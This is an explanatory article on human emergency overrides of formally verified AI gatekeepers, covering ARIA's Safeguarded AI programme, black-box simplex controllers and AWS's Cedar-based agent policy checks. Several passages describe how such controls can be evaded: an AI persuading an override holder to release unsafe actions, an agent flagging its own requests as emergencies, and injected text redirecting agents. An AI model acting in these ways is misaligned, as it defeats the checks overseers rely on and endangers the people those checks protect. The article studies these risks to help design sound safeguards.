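# Human emergency override of formally verified AI gatekeepers

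## What a gatekeeper blocks and what an override does

A formally verified gatekeeper is a safeguard between an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the equipment it controls. It lets the AI act only when a mathematical proof shows that the action stays within limits that people specified in advance. It blocks any action without such a proof, even a harmless one. An emergency override is a human decision to allow a blocked action or to switch the gatekeeper off temporarily. Railways, airliners, nuclear plants, hospitals and constitutions have long had similar safeguards, and their designers have had to decide who, if anyone, may override them.

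The design takes its current form from two 2024 documents. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a family of systems with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its surroundings. A *specification* formally states which effects are acceptable, for instance by capping the probability of harm. A *verifier* supplies a *proof certificate*, which others can check, as evidence that the AI meets the specification within the world model. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) used the word gatekeeper for a workflow that combines these parts and made it the goal of a programme at the British research agency ARIA. By May 2026, in the programme's revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann thought timely international consensus on such a workflow less likely.

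### One decision, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an AI controller opens and closes circuit breakers on a regional power grid to steer electricity along different lines. Its specification contains limits that grid operators already work under, according to *Assured autonomy* (2025): supply equals demand, flows stay within thermal and voltage limits, and the grid remains stable after a credible failure. The chance of breaching these limits may not exceed one in ten thousand. A storm has brought down two lines, and a third is heating up as it carries their load. The controller proposes splitting a substation in two, an unusual step that would send power by a longer route over lines that seldom carry much.

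Before the proposal can reach the breakers, a search program looks for a proof certificate and a checker examines whatever the search finds. Finding a proof can be very hard, so the search may run on a large AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Checking a finished proof is much easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. Because the two programs are separate, a faulty search program can waste time but cannot get a bad proof past a sound checker. If the checker accepts the certificate, the breakers move; otherwise, the *fallback* takes over.

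The design determines what the certificate has to show. In the main workflow that Dalrymple describes, engineers prove a whole controller safe once, before they deploy it. A variant called *black-box simplex* certifies each action separately, so there are decisions to override throughout operation. Before every action, the verifier must certify that a simple backup controller will very likely still be able to return the system to a safe state afterward. If certification fails or runs out of time, the backup controller takes over. It doesn't need to do anything else well. In the grid example, it only disconnects customers, block by block, until the flow on every remaining line is within limits.

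*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the architecture for machines under computer control, with a slightly different fallback. The decision module stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and a second controller extends it into a full sequence that ends in a safe state, such as a car stopped at the roadside. The module tests the new sequence by simulation or by computing every state the system might reach. If the new sequence passes, it replaces the stored one and its first command runs. Otherwise, the next command of the old sequence runs.

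The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with an escape plan that has been checked, and at every step it either gets a new checked plan or follows the one it has. Neither controller needs to be reliable for the proof to hold. In a simulation of twelve robots crossing a circle, the module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and all twelve robots still reached their targets while keeping the required distance from each other.

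*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a setup similar to the invented grid. In a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with its own generators, a neural network regulated the voltage while a conventional controller with a safety proof stood by. The microgrid stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network. However, the theorem applies only if the system starts in a state from which the backup can recover. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly notes that backups in general help only while the system remains controllable. In the invented grid, disconnecting customers may come too late if the third line has already failed and others are failing too.

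### A missing proof and a proof of harm

Suppose the search for a certificate has sixty seconds and finds nothing. The backup controller disconnects 40,000 homes, and the third line cools. An engineer in the control room believes that splitting the substation would have kept the power on in those homes. The engineer could still be right, because the refusal shows only that the search found no certificate within a minute.

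Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, separates the two possibilities by giving the gatekeeper two rulebooks. A permission certificate admits a program and a prohibition certificate rejects it. Until the gatekeeper finds one of these, it can only keep searching. If a program breaks a rule of the form "never do this", running it will eventually reveal the breach, and the record of the run is the proof. But no record of a run, however long, shows that a program will never break the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook with machine-checkable entries can clear every safe program while admitting no unsafe one. For example, a program might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and do the forbidden thing only if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

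This is a worst-case result about programs that may run for ever, and simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are contrived rather than typical. It does not apply to a controller that plans an hour ahead, because a time limit makes every question decidable. But Pérez-Acle also proves that an always-correct checker must run some programs for nearly the whole time limit. For a grid, then, the likelier obstacle is computing time. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) set out to compute the largest loss of supply that could follow if a neural network chose which lines to shut off against wildfires. Even the conventional optimisation that picks those lines, in a version that stays close to the real physics, did not yet scale to real grids, where an operator has less than a day to decide. The engineer in the storm has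 only minutes to get both a plan and its proof.

When a system is about to act, designers usually treat uncertainty about safety the same way as known danger. In the scheme for AI agents in *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026), every mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and an unknown blocks the action just as a fail does. The microgrid of Damare and colleagues has two triggers for switching to the backup. One fires when the forecast safety margin, minus the largest possible error, falls to zero. The other fires when the grid is so close to its operating limits that the estimate of that error may no longer hold. This second trigger is a sign that the calculation is no longer reliable, not evidence that harm is coming.

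A *correct block* refuses an action that would have done unacceptable harm. A *false block* refuses an action that would have been safe, or better than doing nothing. A person who overrides a correct block causes a *wrong release*.

Even a well-built gatekeeper can produce false blocks. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a guardrail as sound if it blocks everything dangerous and complete if it blocks nothing else, and proves that for programs in general no algorithm can be both. A gatekeeper that never lets harm through must therefore block some harmless actions.

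How many commands a gatekeeper blocks depends partly on its design. A decision module that rejected every new command would still satisfy the safety proof of Mehmood and colleagues, so they add a second theorem about when the main controller keeps control. In one of their simulations, four aircraft on crossing paths had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. An earlier collision-avoidance system kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the new one let them come within 1,600 feet of each other. Both flights were safe, but the earlier system turned the planes much further off course.

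The specification can also cause false blocks. Dalrymple gives the example of a rule that caps at one in ten thousand the probability that someone is harmed under the AI controller who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing. In the storm, this rule counts the people the split might newly endanger but not those it would spare a blackout. Suppose the split kept 40,000 homes heated but moved a hospital onto a weaker line, creating a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm to a patient. A correct proof could then show that the split violates the specification, but many people would still call the refusal a false block.

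While the line is heating up, the engineer cannot be certain which kind of block this is, but the reason for the refusal helps. Under Dalrymple's plan, a failed proof should produce a counterexample or an informative error message. A counterexample, such as a specific fault after which the split grid collapses, is evidence of danger, at least within the model, while a message that time ran out is evidence of very little.

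### When a storm leaves the world model behind

A certificate holds only within its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a controller proved to meet its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid controller acts once a minute through an eight-hour storm, which makes 480 steps. With the same proof, the guaranteed probability is above 99.5 percent if ε is one in 100,000, but only about 62 percent if ε is one in 1,000.

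Severe weather could plausibly raise ε. According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), grid planners traditionally modelled extreme conditions as hot summer days with heavy air-conditioning demand, and the need to model severe storms and wildfires is more recent. In the example, the world model might treat line failures as independent when ice brings down several lines in one valley within minutes.

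If its model is outdated, a gatekeeper may refuse the split because the model still shows a repaired line as dead. It may also certify a switching action that is now dangerous, and an override can't help in that case because there is no block to lift. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model no longer fits, and disabling the AI if they appear. They also ask for a trustworthy backup, because simply shutting a system down can itself be unsafe, as with the controller of a moving car.

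The backup also needs sensors and a model. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared failures of sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. If ice has damaged the meters on the third line, the checker and the backup controller work from the same false reading. Safety engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one cause makes several safeguards fail together. An engineer who looks at the same reading on a screen adds no independent check, but one who has a repair crew on the telephone may add a great deal. The best argument for an override is probably that a person sometimes has information the world model lacks.

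### Three kinds of override

The engineer who wants the split to go ahead could ask to have that one action released, the gatekeeper suspended, or its specification changed.

The narrowest request is to release one action. The breakers at the substation move, and the next proposal faces the usual check. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a path for a gatekeeper that checks certificates before AI agents may change cloud computing systems. A human operator signs an emergency request. The gatekeeper checks the signature against administrative keys and carries out the action only if a separate emergency policy allows it. Every use raises an alert and leaves a permanent record. This kind of emergency access is called *break-glass access*, which a user can take without prior approval on condition that its use is recorded and reviewed. The paper's safety theorem does not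 cover this path. The theorem concerns what an AI agent can do, and it holds only because the agents never have the emergency credentials.

In a black-box simplex design, even a single release affects later steps, because each step of the safety proof depends on the one before. Once the engineer has forced the split through, nobody has shown that the backup controller can still rescue the grid, and the fallback may fail at the next step for a reason unrelated to the next action. The guarantee returns only when someone again establishes that the grid is in a recoverable state.

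Suspension lifts the check for an hour, or for the length of the storm, and everything the controller proposes goes straight to the breakers. The engineer doesn't have to sign for each action when dozens are urgent, but actions go through that no person has looked at, including any that the gatekeeper would have correctly blocked. The suspension also has to end, so someone must be responsible for deciding when the storm is over.

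A change to the specification leaves the gatekeeper running. If someone raises the permitted load on each line from 100 to 120 percent of its rating, the search runs again and the split may now pass with a valid certificate. Nothing then looks like an exception, and the looser limit stays in force after the storm unless someone restores the original. The change can also affect decisions already in the queue. In He and Yu's system, each certificate carries a policy version, and a new version invalidates every certificate issued under the old one.

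Editing the world model can have the same effect, since the proof depends on the model just as much. Updating the model to record a fallen line is ordinary maintenance, but adjusting it until a desired action passes is effectively an override.

Some human interventions only resemble overrides. Zabolotnii specifies that handing a failed check to a person does not clear the failure. A qualified reviewer must either resolve it or assume authority under a recorded policy. If an engineer confirms by telephone that a line is back in service, the check can run again with that fact. The engineer overrides the gatekeeper only by assuming authority and ordering the split without that confirmation.

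### Stopping an AI and releasing it

Human control over AI can mean the power to stop an action or the power to allow one that a machine has blocked, and the same words are often used for both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reads Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk system. Interrupting is the first kind of power. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the name "Human Override Interface" for a gate that holds a robot's high-risk requests until a person approves them. That gate adds human approval to whatever the machine already checks, whereas overriding a gatekeeper removes the machine's check. In the paper's tests, the gate blocked every unapproved request, and without the gate every such request went through. The tests used random signals in place of human approvals, so they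 did not measure human judgment.

If the engineer wrongly stops the grid controller, the backup controller takes charge and some homes lose power unnecessarily, but wrongly releasing the split lets the action go ahead without a proof, and the whole region may go dark. A system can have an emergency stop without an override, and as long as the fallback is safe, this difference in risk is a reason to give many people the power to stop and few people, or nobody, the power to release.

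Two opposing worries bear on whether a gatekeeper should have an override. The first is that whoever holds the override holds the real authority. If one engineer can release any blocked command, the proofs constrain the AI but not the engineer, and anyone who can bribe, threaten or deceive that engineer can also operate the breakers. He and Yu treat local operators and administrators as untrusted because they might attempt malicious emergency overrides. The second worry is that a gatekeeper without an override is dangerously rigid. The people who wrote its specification had not seen this storm, and the gatekeeper will keep applying what they wrote while houses get cold. It may also break down, and He and Yu acknowledge that an outage of their own gatekeeper would block every change their agents try to make, including any needed in the emergency.

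## Safeguarded AI: where people decide in a gatekeeper design

Both worries depend on where a design puts human judgment. In the 2024 thesis that set out ARIA's programme, Dalrymple put nearly all of that judgment before deployment. People audit the world model and the specification, deliberate about acceptable risk, and decide whether to deploy the system. Once it is running, they watch for signs that the world model no longer fits reality. The thesis contains no procedure for a person to release an action the gatekeeper has blocked.

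### Decisions before deployment

A gatekeeper for a power grid would begin as a collection of proposed edits, which Dalrymple calls patches. AI models draft pieces of the world model from scientific papers, measurements and conversations with engineers, and pieces of the specification from conversations with stakeholders about risks and benefits. A version control system records every change, and people audit all the patches. If the auditors accept a patch that wrongly treats line failures as independent, every later certificate will be based on that mistake.

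Auditing is also the closest thing the thesis has to a remedy for a false block. In a February 2025 call for proposals, Dalrymple asked for interfaces to help people update the model and the specification after a counterexample or a shortfall. An engineer who knows that cold wind lets a line carry more current than the model assumes could propose a patch, and the search might then find a proof. But the thesis has no faster review for urgent patches, and a team of auditors is unlikely to finish in the minutes before an overheated line fails.

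The acceptable level of risk is for a wider group to decide. In October 2024, Dalrymple offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from the social, legal and political sciences to work on such questions. One question was how to determine a society's *risk curve*, a tool already common in nuclear energy and aviation. The curve plots the number of deaths in an accident against how often accidents at least that deadly occur. For example, people might tolerate a fault that kills one person every thousand years but want a fault that kills a hundred to be far rarer.

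If this deliberation works, it gives the limit a legitimacy that an engineer on a night shift lacks. An engineer who releases a blocked action then replaces a level of risk that many people agreed on with one person's judgment. But those people were not considering this particular storm when they agreed.

Dalrymple gave the final decision before deployment to what he called a "sociotechnical gate". Research teams would develop the procedures, and diverse groups of stakeholders would use them to make go/no-go decisions about any new deployment, release or publication. The stakeholders would draw on the proven guarantees but judge more broadly whether the expected benefits exceed the risks, so they could turn down a controller that has a valid proof. They couldn't approve a controller without one, because a system is ready to deploy only after the checker accepts its certificate.

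People at the gate also evaluate whole systems, which suits a controller that engineers prove safe once. In the black-box simplex variant, each action needs its own certificate, but the people at the gate finish their evaluation long before an emergency such as a storm.

### What happens while the system is running

After deployment, people's main role is monitoring. Software flags incoming data that contradict the world model, especially the claims that the safety proof depends on. The thesis does not specify whether an alert would disable the AI, summon an engineer or only be logged. A summary attached to the October 2024 call lists "run-time monitoring and interventions" among the uses of the human interface but does not identify who may intervene or how, so an intervention could be a stop, a patch or a release.

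When certification fails, the system automatically switches to the backup controller. The thesis neither provides for nor forbids a person reversing that switch, suspending the gatekeeper or admitting an action without a certificate. Dalrymple was planning a research programme rather than writing operating instructions, so the omission is weak evidence that he opposed overrides. Whoever builds the first real system will have to decide whether to allow them.

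Existing equipment may partly determine that decision. Dalrymple had in mind both autonomous controllers and tools that advise a human decision-maker. If the gatekeeper guards an advisory tool, a block only stops the software from recommending splitting the substation, and the engineer can still order it. If it guards an autonomous controller, an engineer with manual control of the breakers can still carry out the blocked action, which has the same effect as an override. A company that wanted no override would have to restrict its staff's access to the breakers as well as the AI's, and probably few grid operators would agree to that.

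### A limit of one in ten thousand

The example specification in the thesis, which compares harm under the AI with harm under doing nothing, amounts to this:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, and that same person is unharmed if the AI does nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Applying it means running the world model through the same storm twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. Everything uncertain about the storm, such as where the ice forms, which lines fail and who is at home, is the same in both runs. The storm counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The total probability of such storms must be less than one in ten thousand.

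Suppose 100,000 equally likely storms represent all the possibilities. Splitting the substation passes if it newly harms someone in eight of them, but fails if it newly harms someone in twelve, even if it also prevents deaths from cold in 3,000 other storms.

Doing nothing always passes, because the two runs are then identical and the probability that someone is harmed in one but not the other is exactly zero. The gatekeeper therefore always has at least one option it can certify, which is convenient for engineers. This is also the clearest case of the worry about rigidity, since no amount of harm from inaction can count against a refusal.

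The result also depends on whether "nothing" means that the breakers stay where they are or that the backup controller starts disconnecting homes. A person harmed in both runs does not count, so a worse baseline makes the AI's actions easier to certify. Whoever defines the baseline therefore has some of an override holder's power, and uses it long before any emergency.

The formula counts storms in which the AI newly harms anyone, so a storm with one such victim weighs as much as a storm with a thousand. A risk curve would distinguish these cases. The limit also covers the system's whole course of action. If a gatekeeper instead allowed a risk of one in ten thousand for each of the 480 one-minute steps in an eight-hour storm, the total risk could approach 5 percent.

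In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple kept the comparison with doing nothing but also pointed to work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern on measuring harm and regret. Regret is the gap between how a choice turns out and how the best available choice would have turned out in the same circumstances. Under a limit on regret, the cold homes would count against a refusal, which would prevent some false blocks without any override. But doing nothing would no longer pass automatically, so on a bad enough night the gatekeeper might be unable to certify any option. In the same revision, Dalrymple also called for specifications that focus on harm caused from within the system itself, which is closer to the original rule.

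### The change of plan

ARIA sought to fund the organisation that came closest to a working sociotechnical gate, but it was never set up. In June 2025, ARIA's call for proposals offered £18 million to a single non-profit that would develop the machine-learning part of the workflow. Powerful AI would stay contained in a secure facility, and only narrower applications with safety guarantees would leave it. For-profit companies were not eligible for the money, and universities could not host the work directly. The non-profit needed a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about development, deployment and release served humanity.

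ARIA cancelled the competition that autumn. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann reported that the £18 million originally meant for fine-tuning machine-learning models had gone to software for writing models and specifications and for finding and checking proofs. Ammann also turned the programme toward making society more resilient, because international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. ARIA dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

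The 2026 thesis has no go/no-go gate for deployment and, like the 2024 one, no procedure for an emergency release. It keeps run-time monitoring and the option of certifying how a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller behave together. Such a certificate would not cover a person who overrules the monitor unless the model included that person. Ammann asks which institutions could keep verified systems accountable and open to challenge, but challenging a decision afterward is little help to an engineer who has ten minutes to act.

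The turn to cybersecurity probably postpones the hardest part of the override question. Developers usually verify software before they ship it, so a missing proof delays a release but doesn't interrupt a service such as heating. An urgent repair for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting is one exception. Even so, the programme's first projects may provide little evidence about overrides under time pressure.

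The loss of consensus matters more. In 2024, Dalrymple modelled international cooperation as a two-player game. Each player chooses either a safe design with quantitative guarantees or mainstream AI. Payoffs range from 0 for a catastrophic accident to 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well.

| Own choice | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
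| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Let q be the probability that the rival sticks to the safe design. The safe design is then worth 0.66q + 0.08(1 − q), and mainstream AI is worth 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q). The safe design is better only if q is above about 57 percent. This threshold is only an illustration, because the payoffs rest on assumed inputs, including a 50 percent chance of an accident with mainstream AI and a 0.6 percent chance with the safe design.

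In the game, a secret override would undermine an agreement. If a rival can switch off its gatekeeper unseen, its promise to use the safe design is less credible, and q falls. Countries that shared a gatekeeper workflow would therefore have good reason to demand notice of every override, or a vote on it. Without a shared workflow, each company, utility or government is likely to write its own rules.

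Powerful AI is also available without any gatekeeper. ARIA concluded that progress had disproved its earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. An engineer whose gatekeeper refuses a plan may be able to get the same plan from an unguarded model and carry it out by hand. This is a practical argument for an official override, since a signed and recorded exception is better than an unrecorded workaround.

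### Other proposals and changes that need several signatures

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues also wanted people to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally by collective deliberation. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system does not give anyone the power to release a blocked action.

The paper also ranks ways of specifying safety from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything humans might want. A pool of human judges using their intuition is at level 1. On this scale, an override replaces a formal specification with something near the bottom. That is normally a bad trade, but it may be a good one if the storm has made the model behind the formal answer obsolete.

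Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, had earlier proposed building the safeguard into hardware. Their *Provably safe systems* (2023) describes secure devices that permit an action only if it provably complies with a formal rule, called a provable contract. Further rules, called meta-contracts, would control how anyone creates or changes a contract. Under this scheme, an engineer could make an emergency exception only if the contract already included it or a meta-contract allowed adding it.

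The two also hoped to base world models on the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach very ambitious because it needs immense computation. They add that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on facts about the starting conditions that physics alone cannot supply. The condition of an iced-up line in the storm is one such fact.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, describes a related proposal for devices called FlexHEGs. A FlexHEG places an additional processor beside an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and this processor checks whether the chip's use complies with agreed rules. Changing the rules requires signatures from several parties. If rival governments hold the signing keys, none of them can loosen the rules alone.

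This answers the worry that whoever controls the override has the real authority, because no single party controls it. But collecting signatures takes time, and one party can block a change that everyone else needs by refusing to sign. For a rule about training AI models, a delay of several weeks may be acceptable. On a power grid, the signatories would have to be on duty all night and able to judge a switching plan in minutes. A changed rule would also stay in force after the storm unless the parties signed another change.

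### Convincing a person instead of finding a proof

A sound proof checker's answer doesn't depend on who submits a proof or how well they argue for it, but a person's decision can. If a person can release blocked actions, an AI can get an action carried out either by finding a certificate or by persuading that person. A capable AI may find persuasion easier, especially when the action is unsafe. If the world model is accurate, an unsafe action has no valid certificate, so persuasion is the only option left. The override could then be used mainly to release the actions that most needed to be blocked.

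This can happen even if the AI is not hostile. If its training rewards every proposal that goes through, it can learn from a successful appeal just as it learns from a successful proof. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple argued that a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to game than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to hold in all cases. An override that feeds back into training would reduce that advantage.

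The 2024 workflow already has a defence against persuasion. Dalrymple limited the AI models that help people write specifications and world models to roughly human ability. He allowed the models that search for proofs to be far more capable than any human, because a checker examines their output. If the most capable system could present arguments to an override holder, a person would be judging its output where the design had relied on a checker.

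Experiments have shown that AI can be persuasive even in short exchanges. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online against either another person or OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

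With the personal information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 percent of the comparisons where the two differed. The odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent afterward were 81 percent higher than in debates between people (95 percent confidence interval, 26 to 161 percent). Without the personal information, the researchers found no clear difference between GPT-4 and humans.

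The experiment is only indirect evidence about overrides, because the participants had little at stake and the questions were matters of opinion. A trained engineer would have instruments to consult and a career at risk, but would also be tired and short of time. Today's models are also far more capable than GPT-4.

One reply to the objection is to require several override holders to agree. This helps if they judge independently, but an explanation that misleads one engineer may mislead a colleague for the same reason, which would be a common-mode failure. Holders offer better protection if they work for different organisations and have different sources of information.

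Delay is another possible defence, because it gives people time to check a claim and ask someone else. Delaying a software release does little harm, but when a power line is overheating, delay may have the same effect as refusing. A release could instead take effect immediately and lapse unless a second person confirms it, but this works only if the action is reversible. Reconnecting a split substation, for example, does not undo a blackout that the split has already caused.

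The most promising reply is probably to prevent contact between the AI and the override holder. The holder would see the proposed action, the checker's reason for refusing it and readings from independent instruments, but no argument from the AI. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that the AI should not know who is on duty either. The holder would lose any useful explanation the AI could have given, but would still get the repair crew's telephone call. Outside information of that kind is the best reason for having an override.

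Even without an override, a gatekeeper would be vulnerable to persuasion, because AI models also help people write the specification and the world model. Ammann notes that as proof search grows in scale, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and audit. An AI that misled the auditors could get a dangerous action certified without an override. Unlike the engineer in the storm, though, the auditors can take weeks to examine a patch.

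## Permission checks for AI agents and the law on human override

ARIA's gatekeeper for physical systems is still a plan, but companies already sell simpler gatekeepers for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. A power company's agent might look up accounts, pay compensation and book repair crews. Its gatekeeper checks each request to use a tool against a list of written rules and allows only those the rules permit, so it needs no model of the weather or the grid.

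Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced the full release of one such product in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write their rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request that passes through it. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that AWS put the check outside the agent because malicious text in a document or a tool's reply can redirect a language model. The same rules still apply to an agent that has been misled in this way.

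The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always deny, leaving them out when an agent asks which tools exist. This offers some protection against persuasion, because an agent can't talk a person into releasing an action it doesn't know about. But if the right tool in an emergency is a hidden one, the agent won't suggest it, and a person has to think of it.

### What Amazon has proved about Cedar

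A Cedar rule starts with "permit" or "forbid" and then specifies the user, the action, the resource and any conditions. One example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a user named John to process refunds under $500. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and denies it otherwise.

Amazon's proofs are about this decision procedure. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved seven properties. These include that a single matching forbid rule overrides every permit rule, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a Cedar check always finishes, whereas the grid gatekeeper's search for a certificate may not. Cedar also returns the forbid rules that caused a denial, so someone who wants to challenge a block can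 find out which rule to challenge.

The proofs apply to a 1,673-line model written in Lean and do not cover the 15,693 lines of Rust that customers run. To compare the two, the developers send millions of random requests to both and look for different answers. Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs while writing proofs and another 21 through testing. The testing is good evidence that the production code follows the model, but it does not prove it.

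Cedar also ignores any rule that causes an error, for example by referring to information that a request lacks. This is cautious for a permit rule, but ignoring a forbid rule can allow an action that its author meant to block, if another rule permits it. Rule writers can avoid this with a validator, a program that checks rules in advance against a description of the data. The team proved that a rule that passes will never cause a type error, the kind that a missing attribute produces.

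Other tools analyse the rules themselves. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) translated rules into logical formulas so that a solver could determine whether two sets of rules allow the same requests. If they don't, the solver produces a request that one set allows and the other denies. These analyses took 75 milliseconds on average. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) later proved five of Amazon's analyses correct, assuming the solver is sound. A demonstration tool built on that work found possible mistakes in the rules of three of eight example applications.

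None of this shows that a particular refund is harmless. Dalrymple's gatekeeper would use a world model to predict an action's effects, whereas Cedar only checks whether the action fits the rules. Cedar could therefore allow a fraudulent $400 refund and block an urgent $900 one. Whether a block is correct depends almost entirely on how well the rules are written.

### A $900 payment during the storm

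Suppose the power company's agent compensates customers during the blackout. One rule permits payments under $500 and another forbids payments of $500 or more. A family whose child depends on a ventilator needs $900 for two nights in a hotel with electricity. The duty manager signs in and tells the agent to pay, but Cedar denies the request.

Adding a rule that permits duty managers to pay up to $1,000 would not allow the payment, because the forbid rule would still block it. The forbid rule could have included an exception, "unless the user is a duty manager". But AWS points out that such a clause only switches the forbid rule off and grants no permission, so the payment would also need a matching permit rule.

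| Rules in force | Duty manager's $900 payment |
|---|---|
| Permit under $500; forbid $500 or more | Denied, because the forbid rule matches |
| The same rules, plus a permit for duty managers up to $1,000 | Denied, because the forbid rule still matches |
| Permit under $500; forbid $500 or more unless the user is a duty manager | Denied, because no permit rule matches |
| The same exception, plus a permit for duty managers up to $1,000 | Allowed |

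The manager can therefore release the payment only if someone wrote the exception beforehand or someone changes the rules now, because a forbid rule in force applies regardless of seniority.

An exception written in advance is open to misuse if it relies on information the agent supplies. The user's role comes from a login token, which AWS says the language model cannot alter. But the model supplies the details of each request, such as the amount. If the exception read "unless the request is marked as an emergency", the agent could mark its own requests as emergencies.

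The exception can also expire on a set date, because rules can refer to the current time. Rules can also depend on earlier events in a session. For example, AWS describes requiring an approval before a transfer and keeping a running total under a budget. The company could let a duty manager pay up to $1,000 per family until the end of the week, provided a colleague approves first. But someone would have had to foresee that a storm might leave families needing hotels.

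### Changing the rules in an emergency

Without such an exception, the decision falls to the administrators. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions* describes a role for people who create, update and delete rules, separate from the role that the gateway uses to check requests. Anyone with the administrators' role is in practice an override holder. This person may know nothing about the family, while the duty manager who does probably can't edit the rules. Changing the $500 limit for this payment would also change it for every later request.

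Cedar's analysis tools make a hurried edit less dangerous. They can compare the old rules with the new ones and report the kinds of action for which the new rules are more permissive. AWS gives the example of a discount rule that excludes orders containing limited-edition products. An editor changes it to exclude such orders only if they also exceed 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule excluded, now gets the discount. A tired administrator could easily miss this because the extra condition looks like a tightening. A company could require a second person to read the comparison before any emergency edit takes effect, which would add minutes rather than days.

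An administrator can also suspend enforcement. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a mode in which Cedar still evaluates requests and logs the results but blocks nothing. AWS intends it for trying out new rules on real traffic, but an administrator can also move an active rule, or the whole rule set, into this mode. The change to a rule takes effect within seconds. The advantage of this override over an off switch is that reviewers can later see what the suspended rules would have blocked. But suspending the whole set to let one payment through removes the limits on every agent behind that gateway until someone turns enforcement back on.

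Stopping every action is much simpler than releasing one that has been blocked. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an "emergency shutdown", a single forbid rule without conditions that denies every tool call, whatever the other rules permit. It has no matching pattern for an emergency release, and Cedar's logic makes one hard to write. A new forbid rule can only reduce what agents may do, so an administrator can add it without reading the other rules. To release one action safely, the administrator has to find the rule that blocked it and work out what else that rule was blocking.

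If the gateway lacks the permissions it needs to evaluate rules, it denies every request, including those the rules permit, and editing the rules doesn't help. For complete failures of an agent system, AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends written procedures for doing the work by hand. It advises staff to keep offline copies, walk through the steps every quarter and run a full drill twice a year. "Break-glass" here means taking over from a failed agent rather than releasing a blocked action, but the result can be the same. For example, a clerk with a company credit card could pay for the hotel.

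### Human approval as one more check

Most of the 2026 research on human approval for agents is about requiring approval before an agent acts, rather than letting a person override a block. The robot study *Harnessing Embodied Agents* is typical. Its gate blocked 100 percent of unapproved high-risk requests in a test that used random signals in place of people. In a separate test, removing the gate reduced the share of unauthorised actions that the system caught from 97 to 79 percent.

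The same simulations produced no false blocks. In 1,000 trials, the system stopped 490 unauthorised requests, missed 17 and let all 493 authorised ones through. The researchers attribute this to the clear line between authorised and unauthorised actions in their simulation, and expect some false blocks in real use. This is a serious gap for judging overrides, because the tests contained no cases in which an override would help.

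Zabolotnii's scheme is stricter about human approval. Every applicable mandatory check must pass, and a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. A common alternative adds up weighted risk scores and refuses an action only when the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii found a rule of this kind, with a threshold of 0.6, in a vendor's introductory example. A message that was 85 percent likely to be a request for someone's credentials scored only 0.38 on its own, so it got through.

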